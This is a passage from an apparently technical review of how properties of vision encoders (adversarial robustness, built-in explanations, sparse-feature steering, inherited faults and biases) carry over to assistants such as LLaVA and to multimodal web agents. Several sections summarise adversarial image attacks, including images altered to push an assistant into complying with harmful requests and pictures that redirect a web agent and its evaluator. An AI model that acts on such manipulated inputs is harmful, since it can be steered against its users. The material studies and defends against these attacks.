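$$\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|f^*(z) - f(x)\|^2$$

where $f$ is the original encoder, $f^*$ is the new one and $z$ is an altered image. The condition under the maximum means that no single colour value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Since $z$ can equal $x$, the loss also penalises drift on unaltered images. Fine-tuning took two passes through ImageNet, about 0.2% of the computation that went into CLIP itself.

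The quantity inside the maximum is the square of the distance that, in the discussion of certificates, had to stay below $R_F$ for every altered image. FARE only lowers this squared distance on average over its training images. It also looks for the worst $z$ for each image with a ten-step search, which can miss it.

Schlarmann and colleagues do prove one thing. If the image's vector moves only a little, its similarity to every caption also changes only a little. For a caption with vector $t$,

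$$|\cos(f^*(x), t) - \cos(f(x), t)| \le \frac{2\,\|f^*(x)-f(x)\|}{\max(\|f(x)\|,\, \|f^*(x)\|)}$$

In the earlier example, the photograph of the detergent bottle has a similarity of 0.30 to the detergent caption and 0.20 to the milk caption. If the longer of the photograph's two vectors has length 10 and FARE moves the vector by 0.2, each similarity changes by at most 0.04, so the detergent caption still scores higher. If FARE moves it by 0.5, the limit is 0.1, and the milk caption could score higher. The theorem doesn't cover LLaVA, because LLaVA doesn't compare images with captions.

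The evidence for LLaVA is a test on two sets of images to caption and two sets of questions about images. The table gives the average scores. Captioning scores can exceed 100, so the averages are useful only for comparing encoders. The number after each method's name is the largest change made to any colour value during training, on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Encoder in LLaVA-1.5 | Unaltered images | Attack of size 2/255 | Attack of size 4/255 |
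|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 2.25 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA, 2 | 61.6 | 28.3 | 19.0 |
| FARE, 2 | 71.1 | 33.2 | 20.1 |
| FARE, 4 | 65.0 | 36.2 | 26.3 |

So a property given to the encoder in isolation carried over to an assistant whose other parts never changed. It also carried over to OpenFlamingo, which uses a different language model and connects the encoder to it differently. OpenFlamingo's score under the smaller attack rose from 1.0 to 19.7, while its score on unaltered images fell from 53.0 to 51.4.

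On unaltered images, FARE reduced LLaVA's accuracy more on questions about text in photographs than on general questions. Accuracy on the text questions fell from 37.1% to 31.9% with the milder version of FARE and to 27.6% with the stronger one. On general questions it fell from 74.5% to 71.7% and 68.3%. A web agent depends on reading text, so gaining this robustness would reduce its accuracy more than the averages suggest.

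### What the swap establishes

Here the component claim $C$ is that the vector for a slightly altered image stays close to the original CLIP's vector for the unaltered one. The system property $P$ is that the assistant replies about as well as it would without the attack.

Preservation looks the safest of the four conditions. It holds for the weights, because LLaVA uses the new encoder with its weights frozen, but for the interface it is supported only by test results. FARE's loss covers only the class token, while LLaVA takes its patch tokens from the second-to-last layer. Schlarmann and colleagues tried including all the tokens in the loss, which needed more memory and brought no improvement. The patch tokens evidently became robust along with the class token, though nothing in the method ensures this.

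The argument for sufficiency requires no knowledge of how the language model works. The language model already replies well when it receives the original vectors, so if an attack can no longer push the vectors far from those, the replies shouldn't change much. Nobody has proved how close the vectors must stay, so the scores under attack are the evidence for this condition too. They also show that the argument has limits, since 33.2 is still less than half of 71.1.

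Input coverage is narrow by design. It takes in photographs resembling ImageNet's, with tiny changes to each colour value.

Unlike a certificate, tested robustness depends on how hard the testers searched for attacks. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA produce six chosen sentences, each on 25 images. All 150 attempts succeeded with the original CLIP, and none succeeded with FARE for perturbations of size 2/255. Zero successes in 150 independent attempts would rule out only success rates above about 2%, and only for this attack. The attack was much less successful when it ran for 500 steps instead of 10,000, so a tester who stopped at 500 would have overestimated the assistant's robustness.

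No certificate for CLIP yet covers image changes of this size. Changing every colour value of a 224-by-224 image by 2/255 produces a total change of about 3.0 in the measure used for the certificates described earlier, whereas the average certified radius for CLIP with two extra networks was 0.455.

An encoder also can't fix faults that arise elsewhere. Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA 40 harmful requests. With an unaltered image, it complied with 12 using the original CLIP and 13 using FARE, the robust encoder. With an image altered to encourage compliance, it complied with 24 using CLIP and 15 using FARE. FARE removed most of the attack's effect, but the language model still complied with about a third of the requests.

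### Stronger encoders and stronger attacks

FARE starts from a finished CLIP and has to stay close to it. In *Double Visual Defense* (2025), Wang, Xie and colleagues instead trained a CLIP-type encoder on altered images from the beginning, using about a billion captioned images. Their encoder classified 60.0% of ImageNet images correctly under an attack of size 4/255, compared with 35.4% for the stronger version of FARE. On unaltered images, it got 74.8% right, compared with 70.8%. Their encoder is also larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using altered images from the beginning. Earlier researchers had settled for fine-tuning because training on altered images often multiplies the computation by five to ten.

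Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, compared encoders of both kinds inside LLaVA. For the encoders that don't imitate CLIP, they had to train a new projector and fine-tune the language model. The table shows average captioning scores. Both attacks allow changes of up to 8/255, but the stronger one makes several attempts with different reference captions and focuses on the images for which earlier attempts failed.

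| Encoder in LLaVA | Unaltered images | Single attack | Stronger attack of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| FARE, 4 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| Trained on altered ImageNet images with labels only | 54.3 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
| Pretrained on altered web images with captions | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 |

FARE's score falls by two-thirds between the last two columns solely because the attack uses a better search. The encoder, the assistant and the permitted size of the change are the same. The test is harsh, since the attack allows twice the change that FARE trained against. Anyone who had written "scores 39 under attack" into a component claim would have had to withdraw it. A better search could also lower the 41.6 in the last row.

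A robust encoder doesn't always make a good assistant. Of the two newer encoders, the one trained only on labelled ImageNet images is robust as a classifier, but the assistant built on it performed poorly even without an attack. Malik and colleagues suggest a quick test to predict this before training an assistant. They fit a linear map from the candidate encoder's vectors to CLIP's and check how well the mapped vectors match images with captions under attack. The encoders with large-scale caption training did well on this test and later inside LLaVA, while the ImageNet-only encoder did badly on both.

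That is close to what a builder wants from studying a component, which is an easy measurement on the encoder that predicts how a system will behave. But the evidence is thin. Malik and colleagues built full assistants with only a handful of the encoders, and the one trained only on ImageNet was also smaller than the others.

An encoder that must reproduce CLIP's vectors, like FARE's, can go into an existing assistant immediately, but the requirement seems to limit how robust it can become. Without that requirement, an encoder can be much more robust, but each builder has to train the rest of the system around it and establish sufficiency again.

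Further training inside the assistant can also undo the gain. To increase robustness, Malik and colleagues tuned the assistant on altered images, starting with the encoder in the table's last row. With the encoder frozen, the captioning score under the stronger attack rose from 41.6 to 43.5. When they let the encoder's weights change as well, the score fell to 35.1. With the ordinary CLIP as the starting encoder, the same kind of tuning cut the score on unaltered images from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under the stronger attack at zero. Wang and colleagues likewise report that an assistant with the ordinary CLIP broke down completely under such training.

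### Photographs that no attacker altered

All these encoders learned to ignore tiny changes spread over an image. A misleading label on a bottle is a large change in one place, and an awkward camera angle isn't a change to an existing image at all. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) tests 22 models on three kinds of difficult image. One set contains photographs of objects with misleading words physically attached. Another, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 unedited photographs that people find easy but an older network got wrong. The third contains generated pictures of animals in settings chosen to cause errors, such as fog.

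Robust versions of CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases. They correctly classified 31.6% of the photographs with attached words and 34.2% of the images in ImageNet-A. Heat maps of the image regions that influenced the classification showed that robust CLIP was still sensitive to the words. SigLIP 2, which was not trained against attacks, did best overall.

These figures are averages over model families, and the robust family includes TeCoA as well as FARE. Wang and colleagues' results allow a more direct comparison because they include the original CLIP and FARE at the same size. On ordinary ImageNet images, the milder version of FARE is 74.5% accurate, compared with 75.5% for CLIP. On ImageNet-A, it is 40.6% accurate, compared with 70.8% for CLIP. In Schlarmann and colleagues' own tests, accuracy on satellite images also dropped, from 62.6% to 25.4%.

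FARE's loss explains much of this, because it keeps the new vectors close to the old ones only on the training images, which all came from ImageNet. The new vectors match the old ones very well on photographs of that kind but can match poorly on others, so a builder who checked the match only on ImageNet would miss the problem.

Jia and colleagues tested frozen encoders with an added component for each task, so the size of the effect in a complete assistant is uncertain. The direction of the effect is clear enough for the kitchen robot. "Robust CLIP" is robust to the changes covered by its training objective, which don't include the word on the detergent bottle.

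Training against tiny changes may even make written words matter more. When Wang and colleagues attacked their most robust assistant in the ordinary way, the optimised changes began to form visible words in the picture. Perhaps writing was the most efficient way left to mislead the assistant after the training had made subtler changes ineffective. Wang and colleagues report this as a curiosity and did not measure how often it happens.

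### Encoders with built-in explanations

Interpretability, like robustness, is a property that people would like to install once and reuse. Maser, Gairola and colleagues try to do this in *Align Once to Explain* (CVPR 2026). Their method, ALOE, converts an encoder such as SigLIP 2 or DINOv3 into a version whose outputs come with explanations.

The converted encoder is a "B-cos" network. An ordinary unit multiplies its input $x$ by a weight vector $w$. A B-cos unit computes

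$$|\cos(x, w)|^{B-1} \; \hat{w}^\top x$$

where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length one and $B$ is usually 2. If the input points in the same direction as the weights, the extra factor is 1. At an angle of 60 degrees it is 0.5, so the unit's output is half what it would otherwise be. Training therefore favours weights that resemble the inputs they respond to. Because these networks also have no constant terms, the output for an image can be written as $W(x)\,x$, a weighted sum of the image's own colour values. Displaying the weights shows how much each part of the picture contributed.

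Maser and colleagues train the converted encoder to imitate the original on up to 15 million unlabelled images. They match the final image vector and the individual tokens at three depths, a broader imitation than FARE's. In one test, matching all three depths rather than only the final vector raised the average score of simple classifiers trained on the new vectors from 75.5% to 85.4%.

The converted SigLIP 2 averaged 88.5% on ten classification datasets, compared with 89.6% for the original. To check the explanations, Maser and colleagues arranged images of different classes in a grid and measured how much of the explanation for one class fell on that class's image. The converted model's explanations scored 81.0%, while a leading method for explaining the original encoder scored 54.4%.

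The weighted sum is exact, but only for that image, because covering part of the picture changes the weights as well as the input. This may be why another method, LIME, was better at finding the image regions whose removal most reduces SigLIP 2's confidence. A component claim has to hold over a set of images, so an exact account of one output doesn't yet qualify.

ALOE's drop-in claim is also uncertain, because its output vectors may differ in length from the original encoder's. Its training compares vectors by cosine similarity, the same measure that let TeCoA's vectors change length. A further penalty keeps the sizes of the weights close to the original's, which should help but doesn't guarantee that the output vectors keep their lengths. A change in length might affect an existing assistant's projector, but it would hardly affect the results of most of the tests, which either train a new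 classifier on the vectors or compare them with captions by angle.

Maser and colleagues put a converted SigLIP 2 into a LLaVA-type assistant and asked which parts of a picture had led to particular words in the assistant's reply. The encoder's explanations covered only its own vectors, so they needed a separate, approximate method to trace each word back through the language model. For a photograph of a tennis player, the words "man" and "racket" were traced to the right parts of the picture, but for some other pictures the explanation didn't match the word.

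Maser and colleagues suspect three causes. The assistant may have relied on a misleading association, the tracing method may be wrong, or the word may have come from the preceding text and depended little on the picture. For example, one of the traced fragments was "bee", the end of "frisbee", and a language model that has just produced "fris" hardly needs an image to continue. Even an exact explanation of the encoder could not reveal this reliance on the text, because it is a fact about $R$. They call these experiments preliminary and leave a full treatment to later work.

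### Steering features inside an assistant

Interventions on single features go further than explanations because they test whether the language model responds to the features the researcher has labelled. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) attaches a sparse autoencoder to the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA-1.5. The autoencoder reads the layer from which LLaVA takes its image vectors and was trained on tokens from that layer, so the study examines the same interface that LLaVA uses.

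The researcher sets one feature to a fixed value in every token, as in Joseph and colleagues' experiments on CLIP alone. Given a blank white image and a request for a love poem, LLaVA at first wrote about love and whiteness. As the researcher increased the strength of a "pencil" feature, the poem took on pencil-like qualities and was eventually about pencils. Setting a "knife" feature to negative values removed the knives from a description of a chopping board but left the strawberries in.

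To measure this more systematically, the study had LLaVA name the image's content in one word, then compared that word with the pictures that most activate the steered feature. Similarity rose from 0.212 to 0.259 for a white image, averaged over 1,000 features, and from 0.211 to 0.263 for 1,000 ordinary photographs and ten features. Randomly paired words and pictures score 0.185, and correct pairs score 0.283. Steering therefore raised similarity by roughly half the gap between random and correct pairs, which brought it most of the way to the score for correct pairs.

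This is good evidence that the features can affect the output, and that the effect usually fits the feature's label. It doesn't show that the features govern the output in normal use. Suppose an assistant answers "milk" whenever the strengths of two features add up to more than 5. In a typical photograph of a MILK label, the first has strength 1 and the second has strength 6. Setting the first to 100 makes the assistant answer "milk" for any picture. Setting it to 0 in the photograph of the label changes nothing, since the second is enough. A researcher who had only turned the first feature up would have wrongly concluded that the assistant relies on it to read MILK labels.

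Showing that a feature governs an answer requires removing it from real images and seeing the answer change, then restoring it to its usual strength and seeing the answer return, across a varied set of images. The measured tests here instead used a fixed strength of 100 in every token, whatever the image contained. A real pencil occupies only a few tokens, so the language model may never receive such an input in ordinary use. Negative strengths are even less realistic, because the autoencoder normally produces none.

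The language model also receives the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original vectors, so the system in the experiment is, strictly speaking, LLaVA with a slightly different encoder.

#### Encoders with sparse vectors

*Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) avoids the reconstruction by training an encoder whose own output is sparse. The encoder's final vector has 55,296 numbers, 72 times as many as the original CLIP's, and none of them can be negative. Training is otherwise ordinary, and fewer than 1% of the numbers are active for a given image. The sparse encoder averaged 75.6% accuracy on six image datasets, compared with 75.1% for a conventional CLIP trained on the same data, but it was worse at finding the right picture for a caption.

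The text encoder produces vectors in the same space, so a researcher can name a feature by finding the words that activate it most. Qin and colleagues built an assistant on this encoder and steered it on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each image, they set the features most associated with the correct label to zero and raised those associated with another label chosen at random. The assistant's replies moved away from the correct label and towards the random one.

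Since they removed some features and added others at the same time, the results can't show how much the removal achieved by itself. The replies moved further from the correct label when the new label's features were stronger, so some of the effect must come from the addition. They also moved further when more features were changed, which suggests that a concept is usually spread over several features. Zeroing a single "password" feature may therefore not keep passwords out of an assistant's replies, because other features may also represent them.

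Strong steering often broke the assistant and made its replies abnormally long. Qin and colleagues settled on steering one or two features at a time, at moderate strengths.

In this design the features make up the encoder's entire output, so they leave no information out as reconstruction error. This advantage applies only to systems built on the new encoder. Qin and colleagues point out that findings about Sparse CLIP don't transfer directly to the conventional CLIP in existing products.

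#### Labels from the language model

*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) presents VISTA, a method that starts with a sparse autoencoder already trained on a language model's processing of text, with labelled features. VISTA keeps the encoder and the language model frozen and trains only the projector between them, both to help the assistant produce correct text and to produce image tokens that the text autoencoder can reconstruct. If the autoencoder can reconstruct these tokens, its existing labels apply to images as well.

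They matched the contents of the image about three times as often as without the extra aim. Researchers could also remove or replace an object in one part of the picture without changing the description of the rest. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* reports improvements of 35% for removal and 47% for replacement over methods that use only vision features. These localised changes are more convincing than a setting of 100 in every token because they are closer to what a different photograph would have produced.

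VISTA describes the vectors that the language model receives, which are the ones a builder most needs described. But the labels are specific to one language model and one specially trained projector. Someone using the same encoder with another language model would need a new projector and an autoencoder for that language model. The builder is therefore reusing a study of the language model, and very little of that study concerns the shared encoder.

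### Written words

In the interventions relevant to the detergent bottle, Joseph and colleagues found that 10–15% of neurons and features were steerable. A builder who chooses a feature by its label alone therefore has a good chance of picking one with no clear effect on CLIP's output. Joseph and colleagues also defended against misleading written labels by suppressing features that respond to writing, which worked best in the middle layers.

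This may carry over to LLaVA, because the later layers compute the patch tokens from the middle layers' output. Removing the word in the middle layers should therefore remove some of it from the tokens that LLaVA takes. But Joseph and colleagues measured CLIP's choice among labels, which depends on the pooled embedding, and the word could remain in the patch tokens after it is gone from that embedding. A simple experiment would settle this by suppressing the same features inside LLaVA, then asking what is in the bottle and, separately, what the label says.

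The second question matters because a successful defence might stop the assistant from reading text. That could be acceptable in a robot that only fetches bottles by shape, but it would not work for a web agent, which has to read buttons. Ideally, an intervention would let the assistant read the word without letting the word override the object. Experiments on the encoder alone cannot show that an intervention achieves this, because the word is weighed against the object partly in the language model.

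### Agents with several components

An agent has more places where a robust or well-understood encoder can fail to help. Besides the model that chooses actions, it may contain a second model that captions images, an evaluator that checks whether an attempt succeeded, or a search procedure that scores possible next steps. Several of these components may receive the same screenshot.

*Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (ICLR 2025) represents a web agent as a graph whose arrows show which component passes its output to which, and traces the effect of a misleading image along those arrows. An attacker who subtly changed one picture on a page could often redirect agents built on leading commercial models. Adding an evaluator or a search procedure usually improves an agent's ordinary performance, but it also gave attackers another component to target, and the resulting agents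 could be less robust than simpler ones.

An extra check can increase an attacker's chance of success even if the component that chooses actions stays the same. Suppose a misleading picture gives an agent a 30% chance of choosing the attacker's action. If an evaluator catches 80% of those choices and the agent then stops, the chance falls to 6%. Now suppose the picture also misleads the evaluator, so that it rejects the correct action, accepts the attacker's and lets the agent try up to three times. If the attempts are independent, the attacker's chance of success is $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, more than double the chance without the evaluator.

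A robust encoder in the component that chooses actions would lower the 30%, but it wouldn't protect an evaluator that still uses an ordinary encoder. Using the same robust encoder in both might help more, but any image that defeats it may then defeat both components, so their failures would no longer be independent.

Many agents can't simply use the public FARE encoder. MolmoWeb's builders fine-tuned its SigLIP 2 encoder with the rest of the model, so a replacement would have to imitate MolmoWeb's version rather than Google's. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying their method after such a system has finished training, using the system's own encoder as the original. This would take little computation, but they didn't test it. The agent's builders could reuse the training recipe, but they would have to repeat the measurements on their own encoder, using screenshots instead of ImageNet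 photographs.

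## Faults that systems inherit from their encoder

If an encoder gives two images exactly the same vectors at the interface, nothing that relies on those vectors alone can tell the images apart. We can infer this kind of fault without evidence about the rest of the system, but we need some such evidence, like LLaVA's scores under attack, to infer that a good result for an encoder also holds for the system.

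The proof takes one line. In the earlier notation, if $E^*(x_1) = E^*(x_2)$, then for any other input $u$,

$$R(E^*(x_1), u) = R(E^*(x_2), u)$$

because $R$ receives the same inputs both times. Suppose $x_1$ shows a bottle of milk and $x_2$ a bottle of detergent. Asked what is in the bottle, a deterministic assistant gives the same answer twice, so it is wrong at least once. This is true of every possible $R$, so nobody has to establish sufficiency. Preservation and input coverage still matter, since the vectors have to be identical in the finished system and both images have to be ones it will receive.

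Many assistants choose their words partly at random, in which case identical vectors give identical probabilities for each answer. If the assistant answers "milk" with probability $p$, it answers "detergent" with probability at most $1-p$. Its chance of getting both images right in separate queries is therefore at most $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 25%.

Different photographs rarely have exactly the same vectors, unless shrinking them to the encoder's input size erases their only difference. The argument doesn't hold for vectors that are merely close, because the next layer can amplify a small difference. For example, if the vectors differ only in one number, which is 0.50 for milk and 0.51 for detergent, the next layer can subtract 0.505 and multiply by 1,000 to get −5 and +5. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) found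 some evidence that language models do make up for weak vectors. When they restricted the exchange of information between image tokens inside the CLIP encoders of three assistants, the language models largely recovered the lost performance.

Even when an encoder gives two images exactly the same vector, a system built on it may still be able to distinguish them. A second encoder or an earlier layer of the same one may give them different vectors. Fine-tuning can also make the vectors differ, unless the images were already identical when they entered the encoder. The system's other inputs can differ too. A robot that moves its camera gets a new image, and the bottle's weight may show which bottle it is.

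### Pairs of images that CLIP confuses

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, looked for pairs of images that come close to this condition. They searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 between their CLIP embeddings but below 0.6 between their DINOv2 embeddings. The low DINOv2 similarity suggested that the images looked different. The team then inspected the pairs, worked out what CLIP had missed and wrote 300 simple questions about 150 pairs, such as whether a dog is facing left or right. An assistant scores a point only if it answers correctly for both images in a pair.

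People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4V got 38.7% of the pairs right and LLaVA-1.5 got 24.7%. Of the assistants tested, only GPT-4V and Google's Gemini did better than the 25% expected from guessing. These scores date from late 2023, so they don't describe current assistants.

An assistant that couldn't tell the images apart would also average at most 25%, by the argument above. GPT-4V's score therefore suggests that it could tell the images apart in at least 18% of the pairs, since it would reach that score by getting all of those pairs right and 25% of the rest.

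With help from GPT-4, Tong and colleagues sorted the questions into nine visual patterns:

- orientation and direction
- presence of specific features
- state and condition
- quantity and count
- position and relations
- colour and appearance
- structure and physical characteristics
- text
- viewpoint and perspective

They also tested ten CLIP-type models directly, by having them match pairs of images with pairs of captions. LLaVA-1.5's CLIP model matched 20.0% of the pairs correctly, and the best of the ten matched 39.3%. Larger models and more training data helped with only two patterns, colour and state.

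Across the nine patterns, LLaVA-1.5 tended to do badly where CLIP did badly, with a correlation of 0.87. For InstructBLIP, another assistant that uses a CLIP-type encoder, the correlation was 0.71. Tong and colleagues conclude that the weaknesses pass from the encoder to the assistant. But the correlation was also 0.79 for Bard and 0.72 for Gemini, two Google assistants that are not known to contain CLIP, so some patterns may be hard for any model. The correlation for GPT-4V was only 0.31, but with nine patterns its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.45 to 0.81, so the true correlation could be as high as Gemini's.

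Another problem is that Tong and colleagues selected the pairs using CLIP's embedding of the whole image, whereas LLaVA uses patch tokens, which could have differed even if a pair's embeddings were identical.

Changing the encoder tests the cause better than a correlation does. Tong and colleagues fed the original LLaVA a blend of CLIP and DINOv2 vectors. With 75% DINOv2, its score on the pairs rose from 5.5% to 18.7%, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 81.8 to 75.8. Alternating the two encoders' tokens in the language model's input raised the score on the pairs to 16.7% without that loss.

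These gains are hard to interpret because all the scores are below 25%, which is what an assistant would score by guessing at random. The two images in a pair need different answers, so an assistant that always gives the same answer scores zero. LLaVA's score could have risen because its answers became more varied, even if it saw no better. LLaVA-1.5's result doesn't have this problem, since its score rose from 24.7% to 31.3% with both encoders' tokens, but that is a gain of only ten pairs.

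### Information that the assistant doesn't use

An assistant can score low even when its encoder kept the information. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared four encoders with assistants built on them. The assistants all used the same language model and kept their encoders' weights unchanged.

In a typical task, the first image has one marked point and the second has four, labelled A to D. The assistant must say which of the four matches the point in the first image. To test the encoder alone, Fu and colleagues compared the patch vector at the first point with those at the other four and chose the most similar. They also gave each assistant the same questions with a blank image. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two of the encoders.

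| Task | DINOv2 alone | Assistant with DINOv2 | Same assistant, blank image | CLIP alone | Assistant with CLIP | Same assistant, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point in two views of a scene | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 |
| Match parts of similar objects | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 |
| Match parts with the same function | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 |
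| Choose the nearer object | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 |
| Match art styles | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 |
| Find the odd object out | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 |

In most rows, the assistant does about as well with a blank image as with the real one. The ranking of the encoders also changes when assistants are built on them. DINOv2 is the best of the four encoders in five tasks, but the assistant built on it is the best in none. Someone who tested only the encoders would have expected the wrong assistant to do best.

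The comparison is somewhat unfair to the assistants. Fu and colleagues built the locations of the marked points and the method for comparing them into the encoder test, whereas the assistants had to find the points, read their letters and understand the question. Those extra steps may account for part of the gap.

Further experiments point to the language model, though. The same vector comparisons still worked on the image tokens after the projector and through most of the language model's layers, so the information was still there. Adding a few trained vectors to the prompt barely helped. Fine-tuning the language model improved accuracy more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projector on most tasks. It also reduced a bias towards certain answer letters. In the task of matching parts of similar objects, 34% of the original assistant's answers would have had to change for its mix of letters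 to match that of the correct answers. Fine-tuning the language model cut this to 8%, while fine-tuning the encoder raised it to 39%.

Other evidence supports this. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), probes on the encoders' output solved two simple shape tasks at least 99.47% of the time, while the assistants did poorly. But a probe can find information in a form that the language model can't use, so interventions are stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, masked parts of the image to highlight the regions that the assistant's deeper layers attended to. This raised accuracy without any training in assistants from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families, so these language models could use more of the evidence once it was highlighted.

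*Encoded but Unused* (2026) estimates how often each kind of failure occurs. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues used probes to check whether an assistant's vectors contained both the object in question and its correct attribute, such as its colour, material or shape. They estimate that the evidence was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. After allowing for probe errors, they put the lowest plausible figures at 77.5% and 61.0%, so missing evidence would account for at most 22.5% of LLaVA's errors and 39.0% of Qwen's. The shares could be quite different for other questions, such as which way a dog is facing.

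Tong and colleagues blame the encoder and Fu and colleagues blame the language model, but their results are compatible. Tong and colleagues chose images whose differences CLIP had mostly lost, while Fu and colleagues chose tasks that the encoders could do. Fu and colleagues also found a task that InternVL's encoder couldn't easily do, and the assistant couldn't do it either. So an encoder's faults can limit a system, but a competent encoder doesn't guarantee a competent system.

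The two failures have different remedies. A better encoder won't help an assistant that ignores the evidence it already has. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) trains probes on the outputs of the encoder, the projector and the language model, then compares the probes' predictions with the assistant's answers, which can show where the failure occurs.

### Biases that survive fine-tuning

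An encoder can also pass on a bias, such as a tendency to judge people's age by their gender. The encoder may still have kept all the information a system needs, so the argument about identical vectors doesn't apply here. Whether the bias carries over depends on later training.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain with a simple linear classifier why fine-tuning might leave a bias in place. Training on an example $x_i$ with label $y_i$ changes the weights $w$ as follows:

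$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\bigl(\sigma(w^\top x_i) - y_i\bigr)\,x_i$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ turns the classifier's score into a probability. Each change to $w$ is a multiple of $x_i$, so if a direction $v$ is at right angles to every new example, $v^\top w$ never changes and the classifier stays as sensitive to $v$. Such directions always exist when there are fewer examples than numbers in each input. If $v$ stands for printed words and none of the new kitchen photographs contains any, training doesn't change how the classifier treats them. In a deep network, training on other images can still change the response to $v$, so the example only makes it plausible that an inherited fault survives training.

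In one experiment, Salman and colleagues trained an image classifier to tell dogs from cats, using photographs in which people appeared with every dog and no cat. They then fine-tuned it on photographs without people. It was still more likely to answer "dog" when a person was in the picture, whether they had fine-tuned only its last layer or the whole network.

In another, they trained a network to classify faces as old or young, using a dataset with too many old men and young women. After fine-tuning on equal numbers of old and young women, the network still tended to classify men as old. Adding equal numbers of old and young men to the fine-tuning data didn't remove the bias when only the last layer could change.

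Ordinary pretrained networks have such biases too. Networks trained on ImageNet associate yellow circles with tennis balls. Salman and colleagues fine-tuned one on CIFAR-10, which has no tennis-ball class, and found that pasting a yellow circle onto the test images still skewed its predictions. A network trained only on CIFAR-10 was not sensitive to the circle. Faults deliberately planted in a pretrained model can also survive in systems built on it.

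### Conflicting results from language models

Studies of language models seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments. Before fine-tuning, they altered the model's biases by adding noise to its word vectors, removing directions associated with gender, or starting from random weights.

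These changes made little difference. However strongly they applied the gender correction, the fine-tuned model was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography used "he" rather than "she". Bias in the fine-tuning data explained most of the variation. For example, when the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the model's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher.

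Pretraining still made bias harder to reduce by changing the fine-tuning data. Balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies barely changed the pretrained model's bias. Deleting every comment that mentioned a group such as gay people reduced bias only in models without pretraining. A pretrained model has already learned associations with those words, so deleting them from the fine-tuning data doesn't remove the associations. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (Baksi, Singh and Joshi, 2024) reports similar results with BERT, an older language model, though BERT's bias did fall when 75 words that hint at gender were deleted from the biographies.

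Correcting a model before fine-tuning can also work. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) first trained RoBERTa to detect hate speech while penalizing it for relying on the names of groups. They then fine-tuned it on new examples without the penalty. On a test of false alarms, the total gap between groups was 10.0 points, compared with 17.7 when neither stage used the penalty. Using the penalty in a single round of training on the new examples gave a smaller gap of 4.8. The benefit also carried over to other datasets and tasks. Steed and colleagues' gender correction may have had less effect because it only adjusted the model's representations, whereas this one trained the whole model on a related task.

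More recent evidence suggests that some biases come from pretraining. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists study in people. The experiment swapped the instruction data used to fine-tune two pretrained models, OLMo and T5. Models that shared the same pretraining had more similar biases than models that shared the same instruction data. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

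Differences in the content of the fine-tuning data explain much of the conflict. Steed and colleagues' biographies contained the link between gender and occupation, so fine-tuning could teach the bias again even if the pretrained model had lost it. Salman and colleagues deliberately left the biased association out of the new data, so any bias that remained had to come from pretraining. General instruction data probably contain little that would correct a cognitive bias. The amount of data also matters. *From Global to Local* (Ramos, Hirota and colleagues, 2025) reports Wang and Russakovsky's 2023 finding that a vision model's original bias affects the fine-tuned model only if the new data are scarce or biased themselves.

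### Social bias in assistants built on CLIP

Ramos and colleagues ran the test closest to the case of a shared encoder. They chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of social bias and built an assistant on each. For each assistant, they trained only the projector, using the same data, and kept the encoder and language model frozen. They then compared the encoders' biases with the assistants' in 28 ways, covering attributes such as gender and skin tone.

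None of the 28 correlations was statistically significant, and the strongest was 0.61. With ten models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Ramos and colleagues suggest that training each projector for the same language model makes the different encoders' vectors more alike. They measured how similarly two models arrange the same images, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The average rose from 0.940 for the original encoders to 0.994 after the projectors. This increase may overstate the convergence. If the projectors add a large common component to every vector, all images look similar to each other in every model, and the measure approaches 1 even if the remaining differences don't match.

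The weak correlations also have a simpler explanation. Ramos and colleagues measured CLIP's bias by how it matches images with text, which depends on both its text encoder and its image encoder. The assistants contain only the image encoder, so some of the measured bias may come from the text encoder.

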